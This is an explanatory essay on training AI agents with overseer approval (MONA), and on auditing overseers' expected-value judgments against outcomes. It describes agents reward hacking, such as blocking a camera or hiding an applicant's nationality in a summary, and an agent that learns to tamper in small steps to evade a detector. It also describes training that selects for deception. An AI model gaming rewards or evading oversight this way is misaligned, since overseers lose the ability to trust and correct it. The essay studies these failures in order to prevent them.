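Approval alone would not have saved the garden, because an owner who forgot about it would also have approved of sending more water to the pond, and would have given the highest rating to sending all of it. An agent trained on approval can still find the worst version of a plan that the overseer likes. The cracked clay is a similar case. A deeper pond looks more valuable but is also more likely to leak, so an agent that picks the highest-rated depth tends to pick a risky one, even though it gains nothing from leaks.

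### Harms that an overseer need not foresee

Approval can block some harms that nobody has thought of, if the agent would cause them as a way to get reward. Farquhar and colleagues contrast their method, MONA, with the usual practice of noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward to discourage it. That practice fails when the overseer can't recognize the behaviour as bad. MONA gives no reward for preparing a plan unless the overseer can see what the preparation is good for.

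The camera trick in the MONA paper's grid world is an example. Moving a box in front of the camera takes a few steps and is worthwhile only because of a later reward. MONA leaves out that reward, so blocking the camera is worthwhile only if the overseer approves of it. The overseer can withhold approval simply because they see no benefit in moving a box to that spot, without knowing that the trick exists or that it would be harmful.

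Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get higher utility by controlling that thing directly. When it acts, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive over all later states and rewards, whereas an agent trained with MONA has one over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over anything later.

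The theorem concerns what training rewards. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave well, since a model may have learned to game its rewards in some other part of its training. It also doesn't help with the refund email, because although MONA gives the agent no reason to seek out lost contracts, it doesn't help the overseer foresee them.

A harm that fits into a single step can still spread through training if it makes the step look better. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* describes this as adverse selection. Raters penalize the misrepresentations they catch and reinforce the ones they miss, so accidental errors can develop into increasingly sophisticated deception. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 90 are honest, 8 contain flattering errors that the rater catches, and 2 contain flattering errors that the rater misses. If penalties eliminate the 8, and each round of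 training makes answers with undetected errors 10 percent more common relative to honest ones, they will be about 72 percent of all answers after 50 rounds.

The same discussion suggests that people could instead score a fixed collection of described outcomes, such as ones from news reports or fiction, and use the scores to build a model of what they value. The agent's answers would then not influence the ratings. But the agent could still learn to exploit mistakes in the model, and a fixed collection is unlikely to include an outcome that nobody has thought of.

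### Approving what one does not understand

If an overseer has to see why an action would help, they will also reject good actions that they don't understand. In an online debate with Paul Christiano, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has often questioned Christiano's proposals, asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale they couldn't follow. Christiano replied that some actions work reliably for reasons that are very hard to discover. An agent that could never take them would be less useful than its competitors.

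Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't approve such an action on the grounds that it had worked before. Christiano answered that this would bring back the original danger, because the agent might have information the overseer lacks, such as why an action that looked good was actually bad. He gave the example of a system that earns reward whenever its owner appears not to have been attacked. It could produce the same good record by protecting the owner or by disabling whatever would have let the owner notice an attack.

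Christiano also pointed out that an overseer can't divide actions into those they fully understand and those they don't, because any real action may have many consequences of both kinds. Dai suggested that overseers could ask how much they would approve of the action if they had thought of it themselves. They would sometimes miss a bad consequence, but they would miss it in their own decisions too. Christiano disagreed, because people who make sophisticated decisions generally know why those decisions work, unless they found the decisions by luck or by a very powerful search.

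This is the main point of disagreement, and it follows from the difference between m(a) and u(a). If a person thinks of a plan because they understand how it would help, its omitted effects had no part in the choice. But those effects may be the reason a plan scored well, and so the reason a search found it. The same plan therefore deserves more suspicion if it came from a search, even if the overseer understands it at least as well.

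Christiano conceded that the distinction is hard to maintain. People often expect an action to work because similar actions have worked. An overseer has to reason this way too, but doing so can create the same dangers even when approval ignores the results of the action being rated. Dai noted that this could happen to a person acting alone. Someone with an unreliable detector of network attacks might try many defences, keep the one that stopped the alarms, and never learn that it had only kept the detector from registering attacks.

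*Abstract approval-direction*, also by Christiano, says that to evaluate an AI system's action well enough to guide it, an overseer needs to know everything the system knows, "and nothing more". If one of two boxes contains a diamond, the overseer has to judge which box is more likely to contain it, given the evidence and thinking time the system has, but doesn't have to find out which one does.

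This means the overseer doesn't have to foresee effects that neither it nor the agent could know about. If the agent has no idea that digging will crack the clay, a rating that ignores the clay still rewards the best choice on the available evidence. The hard part is learning what the agent knows. Christiano doubts whether, for example, a week of work by people and existing AI systems would be enough to find out, and calls this a big open question.

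Even if the overseer knows exactly what the agent knows, that may not be enough. The feeding routine that drew fish to the inlet would earn a high reward even if neither the agent nor the owner understood why. Training reinforces whatever raised the reward, so it can select for an effect that appears nowhere in the agent's reasoning, and an overseer who inspected that reasoning would find nothing wrong.

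### When do results reveal what was left out?

An outcome-based reward can include an effect that no one predicted, which is its greatest advantage here. It does so only if the effect occurs before the overseer calculates the reward and changes something the overseer measures. A reward based on the supplier's reply would miss the lost contract, but one based on the company's total income from the supplier over a year would include it, even if no one had connected the loss with the email.

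The effect must also be large enough to distinguish from luck. Suppose the company would lose 5 percent of such contracts in any case, and the email raises that to 6 percent. The extra expected loss is £100, so sending the email loses an expected £20 on balance. By the formula for n, establishing that the email loses money would take about 70,000 suppliers who received it and as many who didn't. If the email raised the loss rate to 15 percent, about 56 of each would be enough. Results therefore reveal large, common side effects much more reliably than small ones, which can still reverse a close ranking.

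Many effects are never measured. *What consequences?* distinguishes proximate consequences, which soon affect an action's intended target and are relatively easy to observe, from indirect ones, which soon affect something else and are harder to observe. If the supplier complains about the email to another firm, and that firm then avoids the company, the company's accounts will not show the lost business.

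Greaves adds that seeing what happened after an action is not enough to know its effect. The effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under the other action, which no one can observe. A supplier who leaves after the email might have left anyway. A comparison group solves this problem for actions that a company repeats thousands of times, but not for a decision it makes once.

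Waiting longer lets more of the omitted effects count, but also brings back the risk of multi-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a strategy that makes no sense to people but still scores well may be a discovery, as in Go, or may have led to unfamiliar situations where the reward no longer measures what its designers wanted. They don't assume that an overseer can tell which has happened, or will even think to ask.

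## How can an overseer's expected-value judgments be checked?

An auditor can check an overseer's judgments by comparing many ratings with the results that followed and averaging the errors. The auditor can learn very little about a judgment from a single bad result, but over many results luck averages out and the overseer's bias remains. Even a large audit can miss a bias that affects only the kind of action an agent will learn to choose.

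### How many results does an audit need?

Suppose an action's results are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. An overseer rates the action's expected value at 20, and the result is 5. A result this low would occur about once in 15 times if the rating was exactly right and about once in 12 times if it was 1 too high, so the bad result hardly helps to tell these two cases apart.

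With many actions, the auditor subtracts each result from its rating and averages the differences. The average of n independent differences has a standard error of 10/√n, and a 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For a bias of 1, the interval will typically just exclude zero when 1.96 × 10/√n = 1, which gives n = 384. Even then, bad luck leaves zero inside the interval about half the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting the bias takes

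n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 1² = 784

results. In the chaotic ponds, where the standard deviation is 35 fish, detecting a bias of one fish would take about 9,800 ponds, but detecting a bias of five would take only about 390.

The 784 results can come from 784 different actions. Subtracting each result from its rating removes the differences in value between the actions, so all the errors are evidence about the same judge. An agent learning from outcomes can't pool results this way. By the earlier formula for n, ranking two actions with a gap of 1 takes about 541 results of each, so an agent comparing 50 actions would need about 27,000 results.

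The audit takes less effort only if the results are largely independent. If a drought or recession affects all of a year's results, and this shared luck accounts for just 1 percent of the variance, that year's average error has a standard error of at least 1, however many results the auditor collects. The auditor would then need several years of results to detect a bias of 1.

### What does a pooled average hide?

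An overseer who overrates every action by 5 will fail a pooled audit, even though they rank all the actions correctly. An overseer who overrates one kind of action and underrates the rest might pass, but is more dangerous to train an agent on.

Suppose an overseer overrates one action in 100 by 20 points and underrates each of the others by 0.2 points. The overseer's average bias is almost zero, so an audit that averages the errors over 1,000 random actions would probably show no bias. But if ratings otherwise differ by only a few points, an agent that picks the highest-rated of 50 random actions will choose an overrated one about 40 percent of the time. Further training could raise that percentage by making the agent propose such actions more often.

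Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in programs that predict probabilities. Such a program is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that it rains on 70 percent of the days when it predicts a 70 percent chance of rain. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) argues that calibration on average is too coarse a guarantee and proposes multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) measures the error for each combination of a group and a band of predictions by subtracting the average prediction from the average outcome. For an overseer, the group might be refund emails and the band might be ratings between £50 and £100.

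An average can hide large errors in a small group. In the example above, each overrated action's rating is wrong by 20, but these actions add only 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 points to the average error. To correct for this, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) divides each group's error by the group's share of the cases and reports the worst group. An audit of 1,000 actions would include about ten of the overrated kind. Their average error would be 20, give or take 6, which is enough to reveal the problem if the auditor looks at them separately.

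The auditor must define the groups by what the overseer could have known beforehand. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* points out that nobody can reasonably expect accuracy on a group that can be identified only afterwards. If the auditor looks only at refund emails that suppliers refused, every rating of £80 will seem £100 too high, even though £80 was correct. Similarly, an organization that investigates its overseers only after failures will find them too optimistic even if their judgments were sound.

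### Testing each kind of action

Testing each kind of action separately undoes much of the reduction in data that pooling allows. With 20 kinds of action and the usual 95 percent intervals, an unbiased overseer has a 64 percent chance of failing at least one test by luck. Making the tests strict enough to lower that chance to about 5 percent raises the number of results needed to about 1,500 for each kind, or 30,000 in total. That is more than the agent with 50 actions would need to learn from outcomes alone.

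Looking only for large biases takes far fewer results. Under the same strict standard, detecting a bias of 5 takes about 60 results for each kind of action, or 1,200 in total. Such an audit would miss small biases, so it suits decisions in which the gaps are large.

A list of groups can also leave out the one that matters. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) raises this problem for multicalibration and looks for groups that the prediction model has implicitly learned to distinguish. An auditor could similarly try grouping actions by what raised their ratings, such as a long explanation or a confident tone.

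### Choosing at random between close ratings

An agent that always takes the highest-rated action produces no evidence about the others. Suppose enlarged ponds would average 55 fish, but the overseer rates them at 48 and ordinary ponds at 50. The agent never enlarges a pond, the ordinary ponds average 50 fish as predicted, and the audit doesn't detect the error.

The remedy is to choose at random whenever two ratings are within, say, 2 fish of each other. By the overseer's own estimates, this loses at most 1 fish per pond on average, and it ensures that the enlarged ponds aren't a special selection. With about 440 ponds of each kind, the auditor would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 7-fish error. Random choice won't test actions rated so low that they never enter the draw, so the auditor may occasionally want to try one of those too, if a mistake would do little harm.

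Research funders have considered similar lotteries. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that calculates each grant proposal's chance of selection from a range of plausible values for its quality. One version guarantees that a larger budget never reduces any proposal's chance. An auditor who knows each action's chance of selection can correct for it later by giving more weight to results from actions that were unlikely to be chosen.

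### Checking the winners

The most useful results to audit are those of the actions the agent prefers. In the example with one badly overrated kind of action, the agent's choices would be overrated by about 8 points on average, and the auditor could detect this with about 25 results. The auditor has to repeat the check as training continues, because the agent's preferences change.

Even an unbiased overseer will usually overestimate the winners somewhat, because of the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) relates this excess to overfitting in machine learning and derives a formula that estimates and removes it without repeating the whole search on separate data. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows for randomized experiments that the best correction can depend on whether the goal is to value the winner accurately or to make the best choice.

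The independent second rating described earlier is a simple way to audit the overseer's judgments, as long as the overseer gives it before the result arrives. If the results match the second ratings on average, the first ratings were too high because of noise. If the results still fall short of the second ratings, the overseer is biased in favour of what the agent has learned to do.

### Heavy tails and slow results

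The sample sizes above don't apply when rare outcomes supply much of the average. For the Pareto distribution with a mean of 11, an audit of 784 results has a 68 percent chance of missing all the rare outcomes that supply half the mean. If it misses them, the results will average about 5.5, with a standard error of about 0.9, so the auditor would reject an overseer who correctly said 11 and accept one who said 6. In such cases, the auditor may do better to test the estimates behind the rating, such as how often a relief valve fails, than to wait for the catastrophe.

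If an action's consequences take five years to appear, the audit tests the overseer's judgments from five years ago about an older agent's actions. The first results to arrive may also be unrepresentative. Suppose half of all projects fail within a year and lose 10, and the rest succeed after three years and gain 10. An overseer who correctly rates each project at 0 will appear to overrate them by 10 if the auditor counts only the projects that have finished after one year. The auditor should wait until every project started in a given year has finished, or compare early results with separate predictions of them.

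### What should happen after an audit?

Audit results can be used to decide whether to use a judge or an agent, or to correct the judge. Correcting the judge makes better use of the results, but it lets outcomes influence the reward.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe a check that failed when it became part of training. Their agent collected apples in a simulated world where the distance between two movable blocks recorded its reward, so it could tamper with the reward by moving the blocks. They trained a detector that caught every episode of tampering by an agent it had not been trained on. But when they used the detector to penalize an agent during training, the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84 percent of episodes, compared with 78 percent for an agent trained without the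 detector. They suggest that developers could instead use a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. That protection would weaken if developers kept retraining the system until it passed.

Correcting a judge can also teach it to approve of cheating. In the loan test, an overseer who doesn't notice that a summary secretly conveys the applicant's nationality expects it to score 0.4, as an honest summary would, but it can score up to 1. A program that corrected the overseer's ratings to fit past scores would therefore raise the ratings of such summaries by up to 0.6, even though the overseer wanted to prevent them.

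The audit therefore has to measure what the overseer values, which may differ from the score. An audit needs hundreds of results, while training may need millions, so the auditor can examine each one more closely. In the loan case, the auditor could change the nationality on an application and see whether the decision changes.

### Six ways to construct approval

How far results may influence approval is a matter of degree. The six constructions that Farquhar and colleagues list, in roughly decreasing order of safety, differ in which plans can earn approval:

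1. If the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, no plan that they couldn't carry out earns approval.
2. If the overseer predicts how useful the action will be when the agent continues, the agent can follow plans that the overseer can evaluate but couldn't have devised. Farquhar and colleagues used this kind of approval in their main experiments with language models.
3. If the overseer delegates the prediction to a research team or a prediction market, in which traders bet on the result, the agent's plans have to make sense only to that stronger predictor. The overseer then has to worry about whether the predictor shares their aims.
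4. If the overseer finishes the task, in an accurate simulator or in reality, and bases approval on the score, tricks that the overseer would almost never complete earn nothing. But the agent can still steer the overseer into completing one unknowingly, as happened with the frozen model in the loan test.
5. If the agent finishes the task in a simulator, the incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the agent gains nothing from exploiting features of the real world that the simulator lacks.
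6. If the overseer calculates approval from a full run in reality, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning and nothing remains of its protection.

An overseer who relies on a prediction market can approve an action because of an exploit before anyone has seen the result. In the loan case, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and bet on it. They have no reason to mention that the overseer would object. The overseer sees a high price and approves the summary, rewarding the trick without understanding it.

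In his interview with Filan (2025), Lindner agreed that the danger comes from an overseer who foresees a high score but not how the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the score has no reason to approve of the trick, and one who understands the method will reject it. Lindner thought such partial foresight was unlikely when a person simply imagines the consequences of an action, but he accepted the prediction market as an example. Filan suggested another: an agent sets up a company with a sensible goal, and the overseer can predict its profits but not the sketchy way it will make them. Lindner said he had no general answer to such cases.

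Audits can make this problem worse. An organization that keeps the overseers who best predict the measured score will tend to select people or programs that foresee the gains from exploits, whether or not they recognize the exploits as exploits.

### Learning from old cases

An overseer can still learn from experience without scoring each action by its own result. If last year's records show that suppliers grant a quarter of refund requests, the overseer can use that figure to rate today's email asking for a refund. Adjusting the rating after the supplier replies would score the email by its own result, because the email can affect the reply but not last year's records. Farquhar and colleagues draw a similar line when they exclude rewards for individual steps if someone has derived those rewards by working backwards from outcomes.

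In a method developed by Uesato and colleagues, the agent independently draws two actions at each step, carries out one, and has the overseer rate the other. If the action it carries out corrupts the feedback, the inflated rating goes to an unrelated action and doesn't reinforce the tampering on average. In the apple-collecting world, one version of this method reduced tampering from 18 to 6 percent of episodes, the same rate as for an agent whose reward was secure. The theory assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally, and overseers may find it harder to judge an action that the agent doesn't take. An auditor would also need ratings of some actions that the agent does carry out, since only those have results to check the ratings against.

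An overseer who relies on old cases can still come to accept exploits gradually. If the overseer updates the records every month with the agent's own results, a trick that scored well in January may look like good practice by March. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post about their method, one reader proposed letting a weaker, trusted model act on advice from a stronger one and learn which advice works. Another replied that a weaker model trained to succeed at the task would learn to accept all the stronger model's advice and so stop constraining it. The overseer can reduce this risk by freezing the records before training starts, using cases from other people or agents, and accepting only lessons whose reasons they understand.

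There is little experimental evidence on how well approval learned from old cases works. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested it in the grid world with the camera. Heath trained one classifier to recognize intended behaviour in past attempts and another to recognize the camera trick, then used the difference between their estimates as approval. The best reported agent never used the trick, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under exact approval. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The second classifier also needed labelled examples of the trick, so this design would not help against an exploit nobody had recognized.
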